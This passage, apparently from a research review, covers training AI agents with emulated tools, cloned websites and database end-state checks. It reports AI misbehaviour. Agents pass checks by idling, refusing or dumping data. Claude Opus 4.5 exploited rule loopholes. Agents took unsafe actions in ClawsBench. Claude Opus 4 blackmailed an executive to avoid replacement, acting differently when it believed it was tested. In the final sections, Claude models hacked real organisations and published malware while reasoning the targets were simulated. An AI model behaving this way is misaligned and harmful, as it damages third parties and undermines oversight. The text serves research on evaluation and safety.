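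The most useful experiments train the same agent once with emulated tools and once with real ones, then test both versions on the real tools. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for three kinds of tool. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a method called Simia in office applications.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained with emulated tools | Trained with original tools |
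|---|---|---|---|
| GTM, web search | 0.328 | 0.418 | 0.424 |
| GTM, document retrieval | 0.21 | 0.34, then collapsed | 0.40–0.42 |
| GTM, speeding up graphics-chip code | 0% | 5% | 8% |
| Simia, tasks with two applications | 57.8% | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Simia, tasks with three applications | 27.3% | 34.5% | 28.6% |

GTM is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that imitates more than 20,000 tools. A language model generated and then checked the tool calls and responses in GTM's training data, so GTM learned to imitate generated responses rather than responses from real services.

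For web search, the agent trained with GTM did almost as well on a live search service as the agent trained on that service, and each training step took 105 seconds instead of 661. For document retrieval, Ren and colleagues had removed all similar tools from GTM's training data. The agent trained with GTM improved for about 40 steps and then collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors. An agent that trained with GTM for 30 steps and then with the real tool for 70 matched the agent that used the real tool throughout, but GTM sped up the warm-up stage by only about 15%.

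For the graphics-chip task, the researchers fine-tuned GTM on results from real code evaluations. GTM then predicted with 91% accuracy whether a program would compile. Training the agent with GTM took about an eleventh of the time needed with the real evaluator, but the agent's code ran at least as fast as the standard version in 5% of cases, compared with 8% after training with the real evaluator.

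Surprisingly, agents in Simia did better after training in the emulated environment than after training in the original one. The reported percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the advantage only about two tasks on the first and three on the second. The same model, o4-mini, emulated the applications and judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded, so the reward may have differed as well as the tools.

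Li and colleagues suggest that the emulator's feedback was more helpful. When an agent proposed a bad time for a meeting, the original calendar returned a fixed failure message. The emulator returned a message with the reason, an overlap with a lunch break, and the agent then chose another time. Such explanations could teach an agent to rely on feedback that is never available in real software. In this experiment the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm, since the agent did well when it returned to the original applications.

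Simia's reinforcement-learning method improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Tang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B as a baseline for their own method. The agent's success rate rose from 24% to 38% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, but fell from 43% to 35% on its retail tasks and from 39.9% to 2.0% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The size of the BFCL drop may mean that the agent had adapted to the call format that Simia's emulator enforces.

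### A small model running everything

In Tang and colleagues' own method, Qwen3-8B plays the user and the judge, and also emulates the tools from little more than their names and parameters. When the agent was also Qwen3-8B, its success on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. The gains on τ²-bench were smaller, at about six more tasks out of 278. Success there rose from 24.0% to 26.0% on airline tasks, from 43.0% to 45.6% on retail and from 15.8% to 17.5% on telecom.

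They compared it with EnvScaler, which generates coded environments. With Qwen3-8B, emulation did better on every test. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler did better on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (38.8% against 35.6%) and on airline and retail tasks, but training took 140 hours instead of 31. The two methods also generate different tasks, so the differences in results may not be due only to whether the tools were emulated or coded.

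Tang and colleagues argue that an emulator doesn't need to reproduce the real world. If an agent looks up the weather in Seattle, the forecast's accuracy matters less than whether the agent chose the right tool, passed the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. This is convincing for the weather, which the agent can't change, but the correct answer for the kettle stock depends on what the agent has already done. A stronger model rated six aspects of their simulation and gave the tools the lowest score, 3.77 out of 5, compared with 4.64 for the simulated user.

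### How well models track changes

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model can stand in for tools. They collected tool calls from 167 coded environments and recorded each call's response and the resulting data. They gave a language model the data before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and asked it to write the response and list every change to the data. A program applied those changes and compared the result with the recorded data.

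On the main set of 400 calls, seven models got 99% to 100% of the resulting data right when nothing was supposed to change, but only 10% to 23% when something was. The researchers also tested the models on a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table shows the range across the seven models.

| Changes the call should make | Resulting data exactly right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
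| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Some large changes are repetitive, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily as changes get larger. Blocking seven consecutive dates in a calendar makes seven changes that all follow one pattern. Verifying a login code changes only five values, but each needs its own reasoning.

Even the best figure for single changes, 81%, is low for a long episode. If errors were independent, three such changes would leave the data entirely correct only 53% of the time.

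A model often returns the right response even when it makes the wrong update. On calls that should make at least three changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong updates by four of the models came with a response that was correct word for word. An agent would see no sign of the error until a later call returned bad data.

Some errors contradicted information in the prompt. In one case, the data showed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a request to complete it because it was supposedly "already completed". In another, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them because they treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

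The test is stricter than training requires in one respect: it counts a wrong timestamp as a failure even if no later call depends on it, and a model can't know exactly when the original code ran. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of failed calls with at least three changes, so they can't explain most of these failures. Even if they were the only errors in those cases, excusing them would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on calls with at least three changes from 19% to at most 42%.

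Models made a more serious error when they omitted new records. In failed updates that should have added data, they left out additions 68% to 79% of the time. At the refund desk, the payments service could confirm a refund but have no record of it at the next lookup, leading the agent to send the money again.

In other respects, the test was easier than ordinary emulation. The models received the tool's code and the correct current data at every call, whereas most emulators have neither. Letting the models reason first raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on calls that change data from 10% to 19%. The best of the seven models reached only 25%. Newer models may do better.

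Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments. It got about 27% of the data-changing calls right, more than any of the seven larger models did without reasoning. On calls with five or six changes, it did no better than the best of those models. Liu and colleagues didn't train agents with any of these emulators, so their results show how often the data are wrong but not how much those errors harm an agent's training.

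### The score depends on the emulator

In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu and colleagues tested the same eight agents with three models emulating the tools. On average, the agents succeeded in 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash emulated the tools, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under all three emulators, so how well a model uses tools is evidently a poor guide to how well it emulates them.

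Some failures came from changes to the hidden data. In a hospital task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent used one of them instead. In another task, an urgent ticket had to go to a database specialist, but GPT-5.2 left the only suitable person off the staff list. The agent gave the ticket to a manager and failed.

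In a third case, which resembles the refund desk, a customer wanted to return an item delivered in November 2023, with a 30-day return window in the order record. GPT-5.2 rejected the return because the window had expired by the simulation's date in 2026. Hu and colleagues count this as an error because the task didn't specify a date check. But many real shops would make the same check, so the emulator may have been realistic and still have made the task impossible.

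These comparisons favour Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers used it to create the tasks and to confirm that each had a solution, so part of the drop with GPT-5.2 may reflect different assumptions rather than worse emulation. But Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same disadvantage and lowered the average by only 4.5 points. It also produced the same ranking as Gemini 3 Flash for 24 of 28 pairs of agents.

The choice of emulator affects training as well as scores. An emulator that makes most tasks impossible leaves GRPO with many groups in which every attempt fails. One that supplies whatever is missing lets attempts earn rewards when they should have failed. A developer can also run a cross-simulator test on tools by changing the model behind them, but should first confirm that the tasks can still be solved with the new emulator.

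### What an agent can exploit

A coded mock accepts only the calls its code allows, but a language model may infer what the agent meant by a faulty call and respond as if the call had been correct. Ren and colleagues tested this using calls with missing or extra parameters, values of the wrong type, or unsuitable values. Qwen2.5-14B missed about 15% of the errors, while GTM, which had been trained on such examples, missed about 5%.

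These misses are dangerous when the emulator regularly overlooks the same type of error. For example, if the agent leaves out the payment reference and the emulator always fills it in from the starting data, the agent can skip the lookup every time, as it can in a mock with guessable references. Random misses would not make a bad call worthwhile, because most such calls would still fail.

An emulator may also invent the record an agent requests. Simia's prompt instructs the model to use results from a reference conversation where available and otherwise to generate reasonable ones. In one example, an agent requested the profile of a user named nina_cho_7712, which wasn't in the reference conversation, and the model made up an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. At the refund desk, an agent could guess an order number and receive a plausible order for a cracked kettle. A real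 service would return "not found" or, worse, another customer's order.

The agent's own words can also influence the emulated tool's response. In Tang and colleagues' method, the model that emulates the tools reads the whole conversation, including the agent's messages to the user. If the agent tells the customer, "I've confirmed that your order qualifies for a refund", without having looked it up, the emulator may treat this as a fact and report that the order is eligible. Such a claim doesn't affect a coded mock, which reads only the call. This risk follows from what the prompt contains, and the experiments above don't measure how often it occurs.

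An emulator can reveal the solution if the solution is in its prompt. Ren and colleagues gave GTM the correct answers when it simulated search and retrieval, so that its results would be relevant. Simia's emulator receives a reference conversation, and Tang and colleagues' emulator receives the user's goal.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question, four with precise search queries and four with vague ones. With a real search engine, it finds the answer in three of the precise attempts and one of the vague ones. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the precise attempts average +0.5 and the vague ones −0.5. If the emulator puts the answer in every result, all eight attempts succeed, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about writing queries.

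On live search, GTM's agent performed almost as well as the one trained on real search, so such a leak doesn't always ruin training. The leak may have contributed to the collapse on the retrieval task, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other errors.

Hiding the solution also makes training less effective. When Tang and colleagues withheld the user's goal from their simulator, the trained agent's success on BFCL's multi-turn tasks dropped from 46.4% to 43.0%, compared with 39.9% for the untrained agent. They withheld the goal from the simulated user and the judge as well as the tools, so the drop doesn't show the effect of withholding it from the tools alone.

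Before training, developers can check for several of these faults with a fixed set of test calls. For the refund desk, these might include a lookup of an order number that doesn't exist, a refund without a payment reference, and a lookup that follows a false claim by the agent. A reliable emulator would return an error for the first two and ignore the claim in the third. As with a coded mock, developers should repeat the test with the trained agent's own calls.

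### Letting code keep the records

A hybrid uses code for the data and a language model for the text. One version stores the current data in a database, passes it to the model at each call, and applies the changes the model proposes. This prevents the model from losing track of earlier changes, but when EnvSimBench tested almost exactly this arrangement, the models still got most changes wrong. The code therefore has to compute the changes as well as store them.

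For the refund desk, a call could go through these steps:

1. Code checks the names and types of the parameters and rejects a malformed call.
2. Code finds the payment, decides whether the refund can go through, and saves the result.
3. The model receives the result and writes any free text, such as a note from the bank. It sees neither the agent's messages nor the expected solution.
4. Code checks that every amount, date and reference in the text matches the saved data, and asks for a new version if one doesn't.

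With this design, a guessed order number returns "not found" and the stock falls from 3 to 2 after a sale. The code can still have the faults of any hand-written mock. Someone also has to write it for each service, which is the work emulation was supposed to avoid.

The model can also fill gaps in the data. If a customer asks whether the kettle comes with a spare filter and the product record doesn't cover this, the model can invent an answer and the code can save it so that later calls return the same one. The model should invent only details that don't affect the reward. It shouldn't invent a delivery date, for example, because that could determine whether the customer gets her refund.

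## Does the final state of a cloned site or service show success?

When code stores the records, a check of the final state can read them directly. This also works for a cloned website, because its database runs on the developer's own machine.

### Building, resetting and inspecting a clone

WebArena, a 2024 benchmark, set the pattern for later clones. Its sites run on the same software as real sites, or a close substitute, and contain realistic data, but they don't copy any particular shop or forum. The AI Alliance's registry entry *WebArena Verified* lists Magento for the online shop, GitLab for software projects, the forum program Postmill in place of Reddit, an offline Wikipedia, and maps from OpenStreetMap. Later clones include REAL, a set of replicas of popular websites, and CUA-Gym's 94 generated applications.

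Each WebArena site runs in a container, a packaged copy of the software and its data. To reset the site, a developer deletes the container, starts a new one from the saved image, and resets the logins. With large images, this takes a lot of computing resources when training runs many attempts in parallel. The original GitLab image takes up more than 100 GB, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for a corrected release of the benchmark. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* reports that the company published images up to 92% smaller in February 2026.

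The original WebArena checked the agent's answer, the address of the page where it stopped, or the content of chosen pages. The release notes for ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* describe replacing the last two checks with a recording of the traffic between browser and site. Developers can rescore old runs from the recording without starting the sites, and a change in page layout doesn't break the check. But the recording shows what the agent submitted, which may differ from what the site stored. If a site accepts a form and then discards it, developers can detect the failure only by checking the database.

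### Counting the rows that differ

*LOGIGEN* gives an exact definition of the end-state check. For two copies of a database, a and b,

DIFF(a, b) = Σ over tables T of |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|

△ is the symmetric difference, the rows that appear in only one of the two copies. The comparison ignores generated keys and timestamps, since a refund numbered 731 at 10:02 is as good as one numbered 732 at 10:05. The reward is 1 if DIFF(final, target) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

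Suppose the refund desk has three tables, for orders, payments and refunds. At the start, the kettle order is marked "delivered", its payment is marked "paid", and the refunds table is empty. In the target state, the order and the payment are both marked "refunded", and the refunds table has one row, for $60 to the original card. A changed row counts twice, because the starting state has the old version and the target has the new one. The starting state is therefore 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 rows from the target.

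| What the agent did | Orders | Payments | Refunds | DIFF | Reward | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Paid the refund but left the order as "delivered" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Refunded the wrong card | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Paid the refund and cancelled an unrelated toaster order | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

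Taken literally, the formula lets the double refund pass. Without their keys and timestamps, two $60 refunds to the same card are identical rows, and a set contains identical rows only once, so the difference is 0. The shop should instead count how often each row occurs, which gives a difference of 1.

The last column of the table shows *LOGIGEN*'s graded score. If D₀ is the distance between the starting state and the target, then

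score = 1 − min(DIFF(current, target), D₀) / D₀

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The score measures progress during an attempt as well as the final result. Suppose an agent pays the refund correctly, cancels the toaster order by mistake and then restores it. It earns the full reward, so plain GRPO would reinforce every step, including the cancellation. *LOGIGEN* subtracts any drop in the score from the advantage of the turn where it occurs. In this example, the cancellation lowers the score by 0.4. *LOGIGEN* gives no bonus for a rise, because a step can make progress without being the best one available. So when all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent learns to avoid some bad steps, but training still doesn't reinforce good ones.

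This adjustment gave higher success rates on τ²-bench than plain GRPO at both model sizes tested. It also includes the penalty for breaking a rule that the database enforces, so the graded score may account for only part of the improvement.

The score counts rows without weighting them by harm, so sending money to the wrong card gets the same 0.6 as forgetting a status update. The cap at D₀ also means that some mistakes don't lower the score. If the agent cancels the toaster order as its first step, the distance rises from 5 to 7 but the score stays at 0. When the correct outcome is no change, D₀ is 0 and the score is 1 whatever the agent does, so only the binary check detects any damage.

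### Passing without doing the task

The binary check has the opposite problem with such tasks, because an agent that does nothing passes them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that returned immediately without taking any action. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks.

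An idle agent does even better by comparison on τ-bench's measure of reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It does the same thing on every attempt, so its score stays at 38% for any k. By contrast, GPT-4o's retail score fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight.

In training, grading by final state can reward an agent for refusing refunds without looking up the order. When no refund is due, an immediate refusal always passes, while an agent that looks up the order occasionally issues a refund by mistake. Tasks where the customer is owed a refund penalize this behavior, so what the agent learns depends on the mix of tasks and on how good it already is. If 38% of requests should be refused, an agent that can complete only 35% of its tasks would score higher by refusing every request.

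An agent can also complete the task but damage something else. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, check only the parts of the state that a task concerns. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch the cancelled toaster order. But any check that reads only the database would miss contradictory emails to the customer.

Because the check covers only the result, an agent that breaks the rules along the way can also pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen when an agent issues a refund without the customer's consent. In the original WebArena, an agent could pass some tasks that asked for information by opening the right page without ever retrieving the data, because the check covered only the page where it stopped.

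This limitation also affects what researchers conclude about agents. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench. Each additional deviation in an action that changes data cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds lowers a 60% chance of success to about 11%. These actions matter, but part of the effect comes from the final-state check, because a careless lookup doesn't affect the result unless it leads to a wrong change.

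Some checks examine text that the agent writes. τ-bench requires certain figures to appear somewhere in the agent's messages, so Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, which is one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the idle agent passed. In WebArena, a language model judges some answers. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. The judge accepted the agent's figures of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's flaws inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

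The refund desk would have this fault if its check searched the order page for the words "refunded $60", because the agent could type those words into the order's notes without issuing a refund.

### Correct work that fails

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs by GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks. In each of four set-ups, between 9 and 14 of the failures were actually successes, and correcting them raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Some answers were right but in the wrong format. In other cases, the check missed a change the agent had made, or the agent completed the task and then stopped in a way the check didn't accept.

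These errors can change a study's conclusions. Without written guidance on the task, the agent appeared to do worse when it could take 25 actions (43 successes) than when it could take 15 (49). After the review, the gap fell from six successes to one (57 and 58). Gan and colleagues rechecked only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and any false passes remain in the corrected figures.

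A comparison of whole databases can also fail an agent over harmless extra records. If the refund agent adds the note "kettle arrived cracked" to the order, the final data no longer match a target without that note. Some of *LOGIGEN*'s triggers automatically write an audit record after a change, so an agent that cancels the wrong order and then restores it could leave extra audit rows and score 0, even though every order is correct. The shop should decide deliberately whether to fail such an agent.

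The best-known false failure involves a solution that the benchmark's developers didn't foresee. The rules in τ²-bench's airline tasks forbid changes to basic economy bookings, so the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. The written rules allow both steps, but the benchmark scored the solution as a failure. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

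Anthropic's system card describes the upgrade less favourably, as one of two loopholes, in passages quoted by *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. The other loophole was to treat cancelling and rebooking as something different from a modification. According to further passages in thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour lowered the model's scores but disappeared when the rules stated that they were meant to prevent any path to a modification.

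So the score of zero was wrong under the rules as written, though possibly right under their intent. The original τ-bench paper adds to the confusion. In its example of good service, an agent tells a basic economy customer that it can't change her flight but, because she booked less than 24 hours ago, can cancel it and book a new one.

For training, ambiguous rules matter more than the score on one task. Suppose the shop refuses refunds after 30 days but replaces faulty goods for a year. An agent could replace a faulty 40-day-old kettle and then refund the replacement, which arrived today. If the target state is "no change", training will discourage this even though the agent was never told it is wrong. A clearer rule would help the agent in cases that no training task covers.

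### The benchmarks after their audits

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a leaderboard for agents, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. Some expected outcomes contain the wrong passenger details or include cancellations that the rules forbid. Other tasks are ambiguous or refer to dates that have already passed. Princeton HAL now offers the remaining 26 tasks as a clean subset.

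The leaderboard had a separate problem with leaked answers. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed the results of one agent design whose worked examples included test tasks, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page. HAL has since paused updates for this benchmark.

Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of the simulated users in τ²-bench, including those from the two older domains. A common fault was ending the conversation too early, which can cause an agent to fail before it has finished. In March 2026 the maintainers of the τ-bench family released τ³-bench, with corrected task sets, and they now mark the repository for Yao and colleagues' original τ-bench as outdated.

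Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The airline tasks look less saturated than the others. In *LOGIGEN*'s comparison, the best model reached 99.3% on telecom tasks but only 76.5% on airline tasks. Faulty targets may account for some of that difference, though the airline rules are also complicated.

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the loose text matching. For one baseline agent, this reduced false failures by about 11%. Its subset of difficult tasks has grown from 137 in the paper to 258 in the current documentation, so scores on that subset aren't comparable unless reports state the version. Even a corrected clone can lose tasks over time. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data were no longer available for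 download.

The highest WebArena result in a table compiled by Steel.dev is 74.3%, which the system's own developers reported after excluding 13 tasks. It is not comparable with Gan and colleagues' 38.2% because the agents, tasks and checks all differ.

### Designing a better check

The simplest improvement is to accept more than one final state. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the targets include every state that a successful agent could reach. If the kettle customer would be equally happy with a refund or a replacement, the shop can store both outcomes as targets and give the reward when DIFF is 0 for either.

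Listing every acceptable database becomes impractical once agents can write free text. The shop can instead divide the possible changes into three groups:

- changes that must happen, such as the $60 refund
- changes that may happen, such as a note on the order
- everything else, which must stay the same

An attempt passes if it makes all the required changes and no forbidden ones. The wording of a note then doesn't affect the result, but an attempt that cancels a toaster order still fails. The shop can add limits that apply to every task, such as that the refunds on a payment never exceed the amount paid.

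Rules about how the agent reaches the final state need their own checks. A program can confirm that the agent saw the delivery date before it approved or refused the refund, and that it stated the amount before it called the payments service. Judging whether the customer's reply amounted to consent may require a language model. These checks should specify the information the agent needed and leave the choice of tool open. If two tools both return the delivery date, a check that requires one of them will wrongly fail agents that used the other.

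WebArena-Verified requires the agent to report what kind of task it performed and how the task ended, with separate codes for outcomes such as "not found" and "permission denied". An idle agent fails because it reports nothing. But an agent that always reports "action not allowed" would still pass every task where that is the right answer.

Developers should therefore test the check with several deliberately useless agents before they train anything. One does nothing, one refuses every request, one outputs all the data it can find, and one calls tools at random. Their scores are the baseline for judging other results, and a high baseline means the tasks or the check need work. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a scripted solver that knows the right answers. If the solver fails a task, the target is probably wrong.

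Testing refusals requires one more precaution, because an agent that refuses everyone will be right about some customers. The shop can write these tasks in pairs. For example, two customers send the same opening message about a cracked kettle, but one kettle arrived 20 days ago and the other 40. An agent that refuses everyone passes only one task in each pair, so the share of pairs it gets entirely right is zero.

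### What a clone leaves out

A perfect check on a clone covers only what can happen on the clone. But live websites change their content and layout, which causes problems for developers who test on them. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This made a leading open-source agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low. *Web$hell* also had to discard questions from a live-web benchmark when the pages disappeared or no longer contained the answer. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) reports persistent shortcomings in how researchers evaluate agents on the live web.

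A clone avoids these problems because it doesn't change, but this also means that an agent trained on it never has to cope with a menu that moved overnight. WebArena's newer images also sign the agent in automatically, so it never encounters an expired session or a code sent to a phone. Many commercial sites try to detect and block automated visitors, but a typical clone doesn't. Some obstacles remain. WebArena's Reddit clone limits how often a user can act, which prevented agents from completing some tasks.

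Developers can add some of the failures that a clone lacks. In *WAREX*, Kara describes a tool that sits between the agent and the site and simulates common website failures. With these failures added, success rates dropped significantly on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of recovery from these failures raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. The tool requires no changes to the clone, so a developer could also use it with the refund desk's website.

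## Do agents become careless when actions have no consequences?

In training, a deletion, payment or message has no consequences for the agent unless the reward accounts for it. A misdirected email reaches no real person, and resetting the environment undoes any damage before the next attempt.

The carelessness hypothesis is that agents that lose no reward for harming other people during training will more often take risky actions on real services without checking them first than agents that train on the same tasks but do lose reward for such harm.

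Agents could become careless in two ways. An agent may have a habit of not checking because training never rewarded care, or it may judge that it is in a simulation, where nothing it does can hurt anyone. If someone convinces the agent that the consequences are real, it should start checking only in the second case.

### The price of a confirmation step

Suppose the refund agent ends each case by sending a receipt with the customer's name and home address to the email address on file. In 5% of cases, that email address is out of date and now belongs to someone else. The agent can prevent the mistake by asking the customer to confirm the email address, but the extra exchange pushes some conversations past the step limit, so the success rate falls from 90% to 88%. The end-state check reads only the payments table, so it doesn't detect receipts sent to the wrong person.

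The average reward is then 0.90 without the question and 0.88 with it, so training gradually removes the question. Now let the reward subtract a penalty P for every misdirected receipt. Skipping the question earns 0.90 − 0.05P, and asking it still earns 0.88. The question survives if

P > success lost / harm prevented = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

If only one address in 1,000 is out of date, P has to exceed 20.

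With GRPO, even a large penalty isn't enough, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a task complete the refund, but one sends the receipt to a stranger. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.4 or 1,000. Now suppose that in each group four attempts ask whether the address is current and four skip the question. If one address in 1,000 is out of date, even a very large penalty lowers the average advantage of skipping, relative to asking, by only about 0.003. The higher success rate of skipping raises it by about 0.05, so training still favors skipping.

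The shop can make outdated addresses much more common in training. Instead of penalizing the harm itself, it can also deduct a little reward whenever the agent sends a receipt to an unconfirmed address. Any deduction above 0.02 makes confirming the address the better choice on average, however rare the harm. In the roughly 39% of groups where all eight attempts succeed, GRPO magnifies even a tiny deduction, just as it magnifies small differences in a judge's scores for manner.

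### Unsafe actions in ClawsBench

ClawsBench has 24 tasks in which an agent can do harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. Li and colleagues score these tasks from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, one that completes the task without a violation gets up to 1, and one that does irreversible harm scores below 0. The other 20 tasks measure ordinary success from 0 to 1.

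The table gives results for six models in the OpenClaw agent software. Each model had instructions for the services and a general prompt with ten rules, five of them about safety.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe actions on safety tasks | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
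| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Across all runs, including those in other agent software, success rates ranged from 39% to 64% and unsafe action rates from 7% to 33%. More capable models were not reliably safer. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 8% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.6's unsafe action rate.

In several of the failures, the agent seems to have acted without checking. When asked for a one-time clean-up, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters. GLM-5 removed a protected colleague from a Slack channel without checking whether the person was on leave. In one set of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared a folder of confidential contracts every time, in a single call.

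These results show that careless actions are common in finished models, but not that training caused them. Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to elicit violations and didn't compare models with different training. The services are also mocks, so an agent could have acted carelessly because it recognised a simulation.

The unsafe rate also depends on the prompt, which suggests that carelessness is not a fixed habit. In Google's Gemini CLI software, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of safety runs when it had only the service instructions, and in 33% when it also had the general prompt. But agents can misapply rules. One rule told agents to reject instructions embedded in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a legal notice that forbade changes to some contracts, treated it as such an instruction, and changed all five contracts.

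### When a model says the scenario is real

A 2025 Anthropic study examined the link between stated belief and behaviour. In its scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. When the prompt didn't ask about testing, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of samples when its goal also conflicted with the company's, and in 86% when the goals didn't conflict.

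The researchers then told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should first work out which. In 500 samples, it gave these answers:

| What Claude Opus 4 said | Share of samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| This is a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No clear answer | 13.8% | Not reported |

The blackmail rate was much lower in the samples where the model said it was being evaluated, but it should have been higher if believing that nothing is real makes models careless. This is probably because a model that recognises a test of its conduct has an incentive to behave well, whereas a model in a hacking exercise takes "this is a simulation" to mean that it may attack the targets. So the effect of the belief depends on what the model thinks the test is for.

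The comparison doesn't prove that belief drove the behaviour. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, and samples in which the model called the scenario real may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its actions. In a later investigation with simulated deployments, Anthropic left transcripts that mention a test out of its main case studies, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

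### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, from January.

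| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Returned to the view that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Parts of a replica of the whole internet | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
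| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Hardly considered that an outsider might own the target |

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be an attack on the real internet and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

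In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the set-up, which had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to believe false things. Anthropic withdrew that account in its September assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

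To test the models' stated beliefs, the researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence edited. When the edits made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each tool output without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

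Neither explanation fits this pattern neatly. If the model's caution depended only on whether its targets were real, it should have become more cautious as evidence that they were real grew. If its carelessness were a habit unaffected by the stakes, it should have persisted even when the evidence was unambiguous. The pattern better fits a model that was pursuing the task and adopted the belief that let it continue. If so, training that rewards only completion might produce both the carelessness and the mistaken judgment used to justify it.

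Claude Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A refund agent could make the same mistake with real money by assuming it may send any refund the payments service accepts.

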